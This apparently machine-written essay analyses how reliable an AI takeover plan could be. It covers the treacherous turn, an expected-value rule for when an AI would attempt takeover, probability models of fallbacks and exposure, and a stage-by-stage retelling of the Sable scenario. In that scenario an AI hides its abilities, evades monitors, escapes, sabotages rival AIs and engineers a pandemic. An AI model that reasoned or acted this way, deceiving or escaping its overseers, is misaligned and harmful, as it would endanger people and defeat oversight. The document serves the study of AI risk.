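# AI takeover plans: how reliable they could be, and the risks of waiting

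## The question and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humans. Researchers who take the possibility seriously usually picture an AI far better than people at planning, science and persuasion, with goals its developers did not mean to give it. Such an AI could try to take control now, behave well while it waits to try from a stronger position, or never try and settle for whatever humans allow it.

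The course that looks best to the AI depends on how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed, whether the odds improve or worsen with time, and how much the AI can get without trying. Some writers think a sufficiently capable AI could plan a takeover with a backup for every step, making success close to certain. Others think any plan would remain a gamble, because the world is hard to predict, people would fight back, and an AI depends on human industry for its chips and electricity. If near-certain plans are possible, an AI has good reason to hide its aims until one is ready, so months of good behavior are weak evidence that its aims are safe. If every plan is a gamble, humans can discourage an attempt by making success less likely or by offering the AI something it would not want to risk losing.

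### Misalignment, takeover attempts and plans

An AI is misaligned when it has objectives that its developers did not intend. Much misalignment is only a nuisance, such as a chatbot flattering its users. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith focused on the kind relevant to takeover: systems that seek power over people in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives. He contrasted such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. His argument has six premises and distinguishes seeking power from gaining it. One premise is that some AIs in use will seek power on a large scale, causing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. Another is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. In April 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5% that all six premises would hold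 by 2070, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

A takeover attempt is an action that an AI chooses partly because it expects the action to give it lasting control over humans. This definition follows Carlsmith's later post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), which lists the conditions an AI must meet to make such a choice. It has to be able to plan, its behaviour has to come from its planning, and it has to stick to its plans. It has to consider takeover as an option. It also has to care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to finish and pay off. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a year-long takeover attempt. Carlsmith regards this last condition as a weak point in the usual arguments, since it is unclear how long a horizon a takeover needs, and many useful tasks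 are short.

Some ways of losing control fall outside the definition. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks without major violence. This would not be a takeover attempt if no AI had planned it. But an AI that set out to win lasting control by persuasion alone would be making a takeover attempt, because the definition does not require violence.

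Any ambitious plan has stages, each of which must succeed before the plan can continue. For an AI in a developer's data centre, an early stage might be to escape oversight and a late one to manage without human labour. A fallback is another way to complete a stage if the main route fails. A shared cause of failure is one event or mistaken belief that defeats the main route and all the fallbacks together, and much of the dispute about reliable plans is over how common such causes are. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a plan has ten stages and the main route at each works 80% of the time, the whole plan works about 11% of the time. With two equally good fallbacks at every stage, all failing independently, the figure rises to 92%. If every stage also has a 5% chance of a shared cause of failure, the figure drops to 55%, and no number of further fallbacks can raise it above 60%.

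### Decisive strategic advantage and the treacherous turn

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out much of the classic case for worrying about AI. An AI has this advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, 2025). Bostrom mostly had a single AI in mind. Carlsmith treats this as one of several types, since a group of AIs might hold such an advantage together even if no member holds it alone. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, he argues that people should try to keep any single AI from ever gaining such an advantage. He expects some of the other types to be harder to avoid once superhuman AIs work throughout the economy.

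There are few clear historical examples of a decisive advantage. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested the American atomic monopoly of 1945, arguing that the United States might have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third said that a government facing even odds of hegemony and destruction would probably decline the bet, while an AI with no aversion to risk might take it. People still disagree about whether the American advantage was decisive, even decades later and with the archives open, whereas an AI would have to judge its own advantage before acting.

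The treacherous turn is Bostrom's name for what happens when a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to defect. In the story he uses to introduce it, automated cars and military robots cause fewer accidents over the years as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, and they release it after its behaviour becomes more reassuring as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, the AI begins, "without warning or provocation", to remake the world to suit its own values. The earlier trend was real, but it misled people because the AI had behaved well due to its weakness.

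The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains the turn in economic terms. An agent does best by cooperating and trading with others until it is capable enough to take what it wants by force and resist a shutdown.

Bostrom warned against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might accept its own termination if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even break down deliberately, in a way that led the engineers who examined the failure to trust the next system more. A treacherous turn also does not require bad intentions from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it does this through ordinary good service, but once it is clever enough, it sees that electrodes in his brain would work better. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can stop it; otherwise, it may hide the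 new idea until it has one.

### Three claims about success

Discussions of takeover often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Defeat:** humans would lose to a far more capable AI by some route or other.
- **Plan:** one particular detailed plan would almost certainly work.
- **Foreknowledge:** the AI could know beforehand that its plan would work.

Defeat can be true when Plan is false. A participant in Grace's reading group cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, where a few hundred men with better technology twice overcame millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from epidemics they had not planned and from large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could also find human allies and work through them. His reply is a fair defence of Defeat but gives little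 support to Plan. If the conquerors owed much of their success to diseases they did not understand, no plan written before they sailed could have deserved 99% confidence.

Foreknowledge requires still more. A plan may be excellent even though its author can't get the evidence needed to know that. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that some systems are chaotic, so more intelligence adds little foresight; she doubts that AI can forecast the weather much further ahead than people do. She describes a possible world in which "only slightly more complicated schemes are feasible" before uncertainty makes planning impractical. She argues that the standard argument has not ruled this out, though she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. An AI also has trouble rehearsing a takeover, since a realistic rehearsal might reveal the plan.

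Of the three, Foreknowledge governs whether the AI acts. An AI cannot consult the true success probability of its plan. It can consult only its own estimate, and it has to weigh that against the peaceful alternative, the best outcome it can expect, by its own goals, if it never attempts a takeover. Carlsmith's 2024 post names the ingredients of the comparison, and a line of algebra puts them together. Let *p* be the AI's estimate that its best plan will succeed. Let *S* be the value it places on success, less whatever it dislikes about the steps along the way, *F* the value it places on a failed attempt, and *B* the value of the peaceful alternative. If it reasons by expected value, which Carlsmith assumes for simplicity, it attempts a takeover when

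*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*, that is, when *p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, it needs better than a 60% chance of success to choose an attempt over a peaceful alternative it values at 60. If it values the peaceful alternative at only 5, a 6% chance is enough.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made it, skips this calculation by assuming that *p* is practically 1. The value of failure then no longer matters, and any preference for a world under the AI's control is enough to make takeover the better choice. He illustrates the point with an AI from Bostrom's book whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and a failed takeover would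 mean losing it, then by the formula the AI needs more than a 99.9% chance of success, so a 99% chance is not enough. One commenter on Carlsmith's post wrote that a takeover can be possible and easy without being rational.

Under the same formula, even a very reckless attempt can be worth making. Another participant guessed that a misaligned AI would put the value of its peaceful alternative close to zero, because its values would have almost no overlap with human ones. If failure would leave such an AI hardly worse off than obedience, it should attempt a takeover even if it doubts the plan will work.

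The AI's estimate can also be wrong in either direction. An overconfident AI may make a premature attempt, one that is likely to fail. An underconfident AI may never try despite being strong enough to win, in which case humans stay in charge even though Defeat is true.

How reliable Foreknowledge is depends on how large an advantage the AI has over its opponents. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, the first superintelligent AI would hold a decisive strategic advantage. With a large enough advantage, even a cautious estimate of its chance of success would be high. But he expects that AI to arrive in a world already full of slightly weaker ones, including some that its own developer will be using to improve security and watch for misconduct. It would then have to predict the behaviour of other capable AIs as well as people, which makes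 it harder to be confident of success.

### Two meanings of delay

"Delay" has two meanings in this debate. It can mean an AI waiting to act. The risk of waiting is the chance, in each period before it acts, that humans shut it down, retrain it or replace it, or that a rival overtakes it. "Delay" can also mean people postponing advanced AI. The harm from human delay is what people lose if advanced AI arrives later, including lives it might have saved.

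The risk of waiting varies with the AI's goals and circumstances. An AI loses little by being replaced if it expects its successor to share its aims, as in Bostrom's example, but a great deal if it expects the successor to oppose them. Competition raises the risk because rival developers' systems improve while the AI waits. Fear can also raise it. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a 2024 post by Barnett, argues that AIs without legal protection are at the mercy of whoever controls them and may feel compelled to strike first even when their goals are benign.

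Whether a year's delay helps humans therefore depends on when it happens. If they pause before building a dangerous AI, they give up a year of benefits, but the delay poses no risk to the AI because it doesn't exist yet. If they build it and then spend a year testing it in private, they also give up a year of benefits, but they have that year to discover that it is dangerous. The risk of being discovered may persuade the AI to act sooner. If its developers keep improving it during the year, the AI may also end the year in a stronger position than they do.

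### The main positions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that human defeat is predictable even though the exact route is not. Their sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and in the online resources for that chapter they describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". They firmly predict Defeat, and the book's story of an AI named Sable illustrates one way it could happen. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed whether a misaligned AI would succeed among three questions that the book does not conclusively settle.

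The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a sceptic, predicts in *The bullseye framework* that a general AI will have defects, and that the worst will appear in tasks far from those its developers built it for, such as conquering a planet. Early takeover attempts would therefore be bad, and people would learn from them. One critic answered that developers may well train an AI in much of what conquest requires, including strategic planning, cybersecurity and getting people to do what it wants.

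Barnett thinks trade is the more likely strategy even for an AI that does not share human values. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes legal freedoms that would let such AIs pursue their goals openly, giving them less reason to deceive anyone. In the *Virginia Law Review*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AIs basic private-law rights would make repeated small trades worth more to both sides than conflict. They add that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

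## The Sable story: a plan with several routes at every stage

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story in which Sable gains control of the world in about three years and then ends human life. Sable usually has several ways to complete a stage, so the story is useful for asking how much more certain fallbacks can make a plan.

The story is set in the near future at Galvanic, a fictional AI company that has just finished training an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, lists three ways in which Sable differs from earlier AIs. It has a long-term memory like a person's, it performs better the more machines it runs on, and it reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems, using 200,000 GPUs, the processors on which most large AI systems run. AI in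 Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a video version, quotes the book's comparison. If each list of numbers were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think what Sable thinks in sixteen hours.

### The plan stage by stage

During the night Sable works out that it could achieve more without Galvanic's limits on it. Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards against escape, but Sable's way of thinking changes so much over the sixteen hours that the monitoring no longer detects thoughts about escape. The safeguards seem to share a cause of failure, since Galvanic's engineers tested all of them on earlier models, which thought differently. Sable solves a few of the problems but leaves the most famous, the Riemann hypothesis, unproved, because a proof would attract attention. It also makes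 sure that its later versions will share its plan.

A few days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies on those companies' networks begin to work together. Their first goal is a copy that Galvanic can neither watch nor switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways Sable could escape and several ways it could then get computing power, without settling which of them works. The escaped copy ends up with 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of the number in the overnight test, and coordinates all the other copies.

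Sable then tries to make itself more intelligent and runs into the same problem as its developers. Further training would alter its goals, and it does not yet understand itself well enough to make the changes by hand. As a fallback, it interferes with Galvanic's next product, a smaller model called Sable-mini, so that Galvanic unknowingly sells the public a model of Sable's design.

Over the next two months Sable-mini gathers money, human helpers and political influence, partly by deceiving people and partly by doing ordinary paid work. Sable also tries to get access to laboratories and robots, following several routes at once rather than waiting for one to fail before starting another.

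After another three months, Sable worries mainly about other AIs. It sabotages competing companies, again in several ways. But some military AI laboratories keep their systems on networks with no outside connection, so Sable cannot reach them. If one of those laboratories builds an equally capable AI with different goals, Sable could lose everything it has gained. This risk of waiting pushes Sable to move against humanity while it still needs human industry.

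That need limits what Sable can do. Killing everyone at once would leave nobody to run the power stations and chip factories, so it looks for a way to weaken human control while keeping industry running. It secretly causes a worldwide health emergency in which it can influence who survives. People turn to Sable-mini for treatments and give it every GPU in the world. Six months later, a tenth of the world's population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. After another year the illness returns, and factories begin to make robots to replace the workers who die.

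Three years after the overnight test, Sable understands how it works and can make itself more intelligent without changing its goals. Each improvement helps it make the next, and it soon becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs people, and it either kills the survivors or makes the planet uninhabitable through its industrial projects.

The plan has six stages if concealment during the test counts as one: concealment, independence, resources, sabotage of rivals, the weakening of humanity and self-improvement. Sable has plenty of routes for getting out of Galvanic, raising money and reaching laboratories. But for the emergency itself, SuperSummary describes a single chain of events in which several people happen to be careless or distracted at the right moment. Failure would be most dangerous for Sable here, because anyone who traced the emergency to an AI would have a strong reason to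 shut down the data centres it runs on.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the story often makes Sable's task harder than necessary by having a tactic fail when it would probably work. His *Book Review* names three "hard steps" that the story depends on: the copies of Sable have to cooperate with one another, Sable has to pull well ahead of other AIs, and people have to miss what is going on or at least fail to organise a response. Each of these conditions has to hold across several stages. If a government identified Sable in its second month of freedom, for example, every route at every later stage would be at risk at once.

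Mowshowitz expects that many people would suspect something, but that their suspicion would hardly change the outcome. He compares this to leaded petrol, which companies kept selling long after there were clear signs of harm. A response that slow would come too late to stop Sable, which needs only about three years. But governments usually react faster to an enemy than to pollution.

Others doubt that one AI would pull ahead and gain dangerous abilities with as little warning as Sable does, because AI has improved gradually so far. The philosopher William MacAskill has made a version of this objection. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* replies that an AI's general intelligence may rise smoothly while the abilities that matter, such as outwitting people or doing AI research, arrive quickly. That is possible, though smooth progress would also produce somewhat weaker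 AIs first, and people might learn from what those AIs tried. AI in Context addressed the same worry by having the Sable in its video reason in words and run as many separate copies. The video's makers wanted to show that a scaled-up version of present technology might be dangerous enough.

### An improbable path to a predictable end

In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction." They explain that any detailed story is likely to be wrong because, although each turn may be plausible, the whole path becomes very improbable after only a few turns. They still think the ending can be predictable, "because many paths lead to the same destination."

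The book calls these two kinds of prediction hard calls and easy calls. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes the book's example of a lottery ticket. Nobody knows how the buyer will choose the numbers or which numbers will come up, but anyone can predict that the buyer will not win. Another of the book's examples is the chess engine Stockfish, which will beat a human player with moves the player cannot foresee.

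The logic is sound, and it answers a common objection. Finding a flaw in one of Sable's tactics doesn't show that humans would survive, just as ruling out one set of lottery numbers doesn't show that the buyer will win. But we can easily predict that a lottery ticket will lose because the organisers publish the odds. Nobody has counted the paths that lead from a very capable AI to human defeat, or the paths that lead elsewhere, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that nearly all the paths end badly.

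They argue first that people cannot block enough routes. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they imagine governments making a huge effort to secure laboratories and the internet. They say a superintelligence would find another channel, most likely one that nobody had anticipated. They add that any channel through which an AI can help the world also allows it to do harm, and that extra time matters only if humanity uses it to change course. The appeal to unanticipated channels is hard to test because it can be made against any defence. It is more persuasive for an AI far beyond human ability than for one slightly ahead.

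For most of the story, Sable is not far beyond human ability. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's authors believe that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity. It could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without rest, and its copies would all pursue the same goal. These advantages are large, but they do not depend on routes that people cannot foresee, so people can study them and prepare for them.

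The story also makes Sable's rise slower than its authors think it might be. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped directly from the overnight test to superintelligence. The authors feared that readers would find such a leap implausible, and they wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. If the leap did happen, the AI would need fewer stages, which could help it more than extra fallbacks would.

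Yudkowsky and Soares concede more about the human side of the story. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they describe the carelessness of Galvanic and of humanity at large as "one of the weakest points in the story." Galvanic could have noticed that Sable was scheming and declined to connect so many GPUs. If it had backed off at the first few warnings, Sable would never have got out. They answer that real companies are likely to blunder sooner and more often than Galvanic does. They add that even if one company holds on for longer, somebody will eventually slip as long as developers keep building more capable AIs that they cannot align. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they similarly say that a group of AIs carrying out the plan would lead to much the same end.

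This answer includes paths that don't help Sable. If Galvanic switches Sable off and another company's AI takes over ten years later, the authors' prediction comes true even though Sable's plan failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a series of AIs make independent takeover attempts, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. Humans could therefore be almost certain to lose to some AI even if no AI ever had a plan that was almost certain to work.

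The series of attempts also has to continue after each failure. After an early attempt, people might halt AI development, which would prevent later attempts, or build better defences, which would make them less likely to succeed. An AI deciding whether to act has reason to count other AIs' later attempts in its favour only if it expects those AIs to share its goals.

### How much certainty fallbacks can buy

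To see what would make one AI's plan nearly certain to work, suppose it has six stages, like Sable's, and each route through a stage works 60% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. With only one route per stage, the AI has to succeed six times in a row, and its chance of doing so is 0.6^6, or about 5%.

Fallbacks improve this quickly. If the routes at a stage fail independently, two routes both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the AI passes the stage 84% of the time and completes the plan 35% of the time. In general, with *n* routes per stage the whole plan succeeds with probability

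(1 − 0.4ⁿ)⁶.

Three routes per stage raise the plan's chance of success to 67%, and four raise it to 86%. To reach 99%, the AI needs seven independent routes at every stage, or 42 in all. The best case for a plan with many backups is that mediocre routes can add up to a very reliable plan.

Treating those routes as independent is a strong assumption. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of Sally Clark, a British mother whom police accused of murder after two of her infant sons died suddenly. Something in a family that makes one such death more likely may make another more likely too, so multiplying the chance of one death by itself can make two natural deaths seem much rarer than they are. Fallbacks can fail together for a similar reason. Sable's ways of getting money may look different but all depend on the same false belief about how closely banks watch new accounts.

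Assume, as in the earlier ten-stage example, that every stage has a 5% chance of failing from a cause that all its routes share. A six-stage plan then has at most a 74% chance of success (0.95⁶), however many fallbacks the AI has.

Exposure sets another limit. A failed attempt to bribe an official or break into a laboratory may alert people, so fallbacks are less useful if trying them gives the plan away. Leave the shared causes aside for a moment and suppose that each failed route carries a 10% chance of exposure that ends the whole plan. Let *s* be the chance of passing a stage when the AI can keep trying new routes for as long as it stays hidden. It succeeds immediately with probability 0.6. Otherwise it fails, remains hidden nine times out of ten, and is back where it started, so

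*s* = 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9)*s*.

This gives *s* = 0.9375, so a plan with six such stages has at most a 68% chance of success. The table shows the overall success probability under each assumption.

| Routes per stage | Independent routes | 5% shared cause of failure per stage | 10% chance of exposure per failed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 49% | 51% |
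| 4 | 86% | 63% | 61% |
| 7 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| No limit | 100% | 74% | 68% |

If the plan has both problems, its ceiling is about 50%.

The last column assumes that the AI tries its routes one at a time and stops when one works. Sable does not wait like this when it seeks laboratories. In this model, starting all the routes at once lowers the chance of success, because each failure can expose the AI even when another route has succeeded. The plan then does best with three routes per stage, at about 35%, and adding more reduces its chance, to 18% with seven.

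A defender of near-certain plans could reply that a superintelligence would find routes that work more than 60% of the time. If each route works 90% of the time, three independent routes per stage are enough for 99%. Better routes also fail less often, so the ceiling set by exposure rises from 68% to 94%. They don't change the 74% ceiling, which is set by shared causes of failure. To raise it, the AI has to reduce those causes, for instance by finding its own mistaken beliefs before it acts.

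Skipping stages improves the AI's odds in every version of the model. If an AI had to complete only two stages, and each route had a 60% chance of working, its chance of success would be 36% with one route per stage and 88% with three. An AI that became superintelligent overnight might have only two stages to complete, so the speed of its improvement could affect its odds more than the number of its fallbacks.

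The 74% ceiling also assumes that the shared causes of failure at different stages are unrelated. If a single mistaken belief is the danger at all six stages, and there is a 5% chance that the AI holds it, the AI takes that risk only once. The ceiling then rises to 95%, which is still short of 99%.

### Two ways to misjudge a plan

Yudkowsky has long objected to arguments that break an outcome into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities. The main example in *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article that quotes him, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or at most 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's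 chance of the nomination at 75%.

Several errors tend to occur together in such estimates. When people estimate the chance of passing a later stage, they forget to assume success at all the earlier ones, and even those who remember find it hard to revise their view of the world enough. They also overlook other ways to reach the end. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a contested convention, never took place. Finally, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

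A variation on the six-stage plan shows how badly the first error can mislead. Suppose an outside observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of success at each stage, or weak, with a 25% chance. The average chance at the first stage is 60%, as before. But if the AI passes that stage, it is probably strong, so the observer should give it an 80% chance at the second. After another success, the figure is 90%. The AI's chance of passing all six stages is 37%, but multiplying six separate 60% chances gives only 5%. When success at one stage is evidence of success at the next, multiplying the starting estimates makes the plan look far too weak.

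Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that people should avoid this style of reasoning altogether. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer when each one assumes success at the earlier stages and the calculation includes the alternative routes. His criticism does apply to reading the table's 5% as an estimate of what a real AI could do, because the table can only show how an answer depends on its assumptions.

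Listing many alternative routes can make an AI's success look too likely, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If someone lists twenty routes by which an AI might win and gives each an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one works is 99%. If the true chance for each is 5%, that probability is 64%. Overestimating each route by 15 percentage points has turned a serious risk into a near-certainty. The claim that many paths lead to human defeat can overstate the risk in this way, just as sceptical lists of the stages a takeover must pass through can understate it.

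When the AI compares plans, it is likely to overestimate the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) shows that anyone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. Errors make some options look better than they are and others look worse, and the ones that look better are more likely to be ranked first.

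In a simple example of the optimizer's curse, three options each have a true value of zero. The estimates of their value contain random errors with a standard deviation of one, and are as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, according to the entry *Optimizer's curse*, so whoever picks that option will on average get 0.85 less than expected. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that the gap grows to about 2 with thirty options.

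Suppose an AI has thirty takeover plans, each with a true 60% chance of success. If its estimates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the best-looking plan will appear to have about an 80% chance. An AI that had resolved to act only at 75% or better would then act prematurely, even if it had no general tendency toward optimism. The more plans an AI can invent, the larger this error becomes, unless its estimates also improve.

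The expected disappointment from the curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler kept this finding in a 2007 correction to their paper, which revised some of their figures. The curse would therefore have little effect on an AI with one plan far better than all the others.

The chooser can correct for this by starting from a general view of how good such options usually are and pulling each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable. A capable AI would probably know all this, since the literature is public, but it would lack a good starting point. A company judging a new product can look at hundreds of earlier products, while an AI judging a takeover plan has no earlier AI takeovers to look at.

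### What near-certainty would take

For a six-stage plan to have a 99% chance of success, the AI needs either many decent routes at every stage or a few excellent ones, and those routes must fail for different reasons. Even with unlimited fallbacks, the chance that a single cause defeats every route at a given stage must stay below about 1 in 600, assuming the causes at different stages are unrelated. If exposure is the only danger and each route works 60% of the time, a failed route can have at most about a 1 in 400 chance of exposing the plan, unless the AI is so strong that exposure no longer matters. Sable is that strong by the end of the story but not at the beginning.

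An AI made of many copies may find it particularly hard to avoid shared causes of failure. The copies can do more work, but they have the same training and so often the same blind spots. A thousand copies checking a plan could all miss the same mistake, so their approval provides much less assurance than that of a thousand independent reviewers. Galvanic relied on checks that could all fail for the same reason when it tested all its safeguards on the same earlier models, and nothing in the story explains why Sable wouldn't do the same.

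The AI must then find out that its plan is this good. To be 95% confident from experience alone that something goes wrong less than once in 600 tries, it would need about 1,800 tries in a row without a failure, and it cannot attempt a takeover that many times. Engineers often need fewer trials because they have a reliable theory of the bridge or engine they are building. An AI could do the same for the parts of its plan that it can simulate well, such as the design of a machine. It would have more trouble predicting how governments would react, and Sable cannot know what happens inside the military laboratories it cannot reach.

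Sable also lacks the time to make its plan nearly certain to succeed. When it moves against humanity, it still depends on human industry, has not worked out how to improve itself safely, and acts largely because a rival may overtake it. By the expected-value rule, it does not need a 99% chance of success. Suppose failure is worth nothing to Sable, and the prospect of a rival has cut the value of its peaceful alternative to a fifth of the value of success. Any plan with more than a 20% chance of success is then better than the peaceful alternative, and a plan close to the 50% ceiling calculated above is well over that threshold.

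## Chess and Go engines: does better planning guarantee a win?

To estimate a plan's chances stage by stage, you need a list of its stages, and nobody knows which stages a far more capable AI would choose. People who expect humans to lose often set the list aside and return to the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which you can predict will beat you even though you cannot predict its moves.

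Chess ratings put a number on that prediction. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score about

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, claims a rating of about 1100 and gives 3549 for Stockfish 14. By the formula, titotal has roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game.

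### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a person with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected the story because he thought nobody could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and be just as good. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves, though they still knew it would play to win.

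Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly your probabilities. You are equally unsure what either program will do next, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought very unlikely, you are probably in more trouble than you realised, because it rated that move above all the others, including the one you considered best. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a bad one by chance, and your prospects have improved.

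The argument shows why failing to foresee an AI's plan is no reason to expect the plan to fail, but it gives no grounds for confidence that the plan would work. We can be confident in Deep Blue because it has a record of games under the same rules. An AI attempting a takeover would have no such record, and the dispute is over whether it would be as good at taking over the world as Deep Blue is at chess. Arbital also allows an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and greater intelligence doesn't help.

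A stronger version of the idea is that people cannot even imagine the kinds of action a superior mind would take. The usual example is that someone from the tenth century, asked how to cool a room, would never think of air conditioning. Nintil's blog post *Set Sail For Fail?* objects that this person did not know the relevant physics, while we roughly do. The reasoning behind an AI's plan might be alien to us, but we would probably recognize its broad steps: getting resources, protecting itself, finding ways to give people orders, and perhaps building robots. If so, people can guard against those steps without knowing the exact moves, although they may still lose.

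### Playing without some of the pieces

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a general AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. In this comparison, the amateur cannot expect to win, so there is little point in discussing the details. titotal tested the comparison by removing some of the chess engine Stockfish's pieces. The engine played at its strongest setting on the chess site Lichess, with one second per move.

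Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten to titotal, a player it would normally beat a million times in a row. The human avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, the human starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides have exchanged their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with.

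Smaller handicaps gave very different results. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, which is worth only one point less than two bishops, it won about twenty games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about thirty more to win one. An advantage helps only if the player who has it can use it in time, and a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference in material.

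titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources too great for intelligence to overcome. Stockfish, though, is a poor engine for finding out how great. It looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and without a queen it loses to such an opponent whatever it plays.

Leela, an engine from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, has versions made for these games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how developers trained Leela's neural network on games at knight odds (in which the engine starts without a knight) against a program that imitates strong human players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that they do much better than ordinary engines when starting without a piece against programs trained on human games. These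 versions also avoid even exchanges, which applies the reasoning behind titotal's strategy to the side that is behind. In Kaufman's example, it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four.

Results for these versions come from Marcogio9, Kaufman and two Leela Chess Zero reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The table counts a draw as half a point for each side.

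| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time per player | Score, Leela first | Leela's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 | 83% |
| A knight | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 | 75% |
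| A rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 | 71% |
| A queen, while its opponent gives up a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 | 41% |

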